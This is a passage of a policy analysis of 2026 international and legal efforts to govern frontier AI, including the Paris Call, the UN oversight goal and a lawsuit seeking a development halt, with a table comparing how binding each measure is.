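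The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Because the promise of testing applies only "where appropriate", an outsider could rarely show that a company had broken it.

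Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). A year is a short time for a UN negotiation, though AI can advance considerably in that time. Guterres cannot make countries accept a framework.

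Only a lawsuit asked for an actual halt. On 12 November Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the companies' own warnings about AI's danger to humanity, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Four of the five defendants were already facing the September antitrust suit, which alleges that they agreed to slow down.

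An injunction would bind the defendants but not developers in China. The court could demand the defendants' records and punish them for disobeying. The plaintiffs seem unlikely to persuade a judge to stop a whole industry under a consumer protection law, but the case might force companies to disclose documents.

| Measure in 2026 | Does it bind anyone? | Could anyone check compliance? | Does it limit training? |
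|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord, September | No | Partly, through auditors | No |
| US-China incident channel and dialogue, September | Political promise only | Whether they operate, yes | No |
| Human control of military AI, November | Political promise only | Hardly | No |
| Call by 22 leaders, September | No | Proposes an institution for this | No |
| Paris Call, November | No | Partly, through testing | No |
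| UN one-year goal, November | No | Proposes independent oversight | Not specified |
| Lawsuit, November | Only if the court orders a halt | Yes, through the court | It would for five companies |

### First steps or a substitute

Supporters can argue that a pause needs most of these measures anyway, because rival governments would have to share tests, report incidents and know whom to call before they could enforce a limit together. MIRI's gradual route to a treaty also begins with hotlines and declarations, and the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. The signatories of the White House accord accepted that turning their promises into law might make sense.

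Nuclear history gives this argument only modest support. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline in June 1963 and signed the partial test ban less than two months later. But they had already been negotiating over nuclear tests for five years, whereas in 2026 the American and Chinese governments were not negotiating over AI training.

The opposing argument is that weak measures use up the political pressure for strong ones. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, treated the accord as proof that companies were taking responsibility for safety, while Amodei called it only "a start". The AI Policy Institute's poll suggests how this could happen. If two thirds of voters prefer standards to a ban, a government that appears to offer standards can remove much of the demand for a pause. But the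 standards in that question were mandatory, and the same voters preferred required to voluntary review of advanced models by 65 percent to 22.

Trump had rejected a slowdown two weeks before the accord, so it did not replace a limit he would otherwise have imposed. It could have a greater effect on Congress, where members who might have voted for mandatory testing can now point to the companies' promises instead. The talks with China are less likely to replace anything, because neither government was offering a limit. They would make progress towards one if they led to an exchange of information about large data centres, but not if they produced only further statements about human control.
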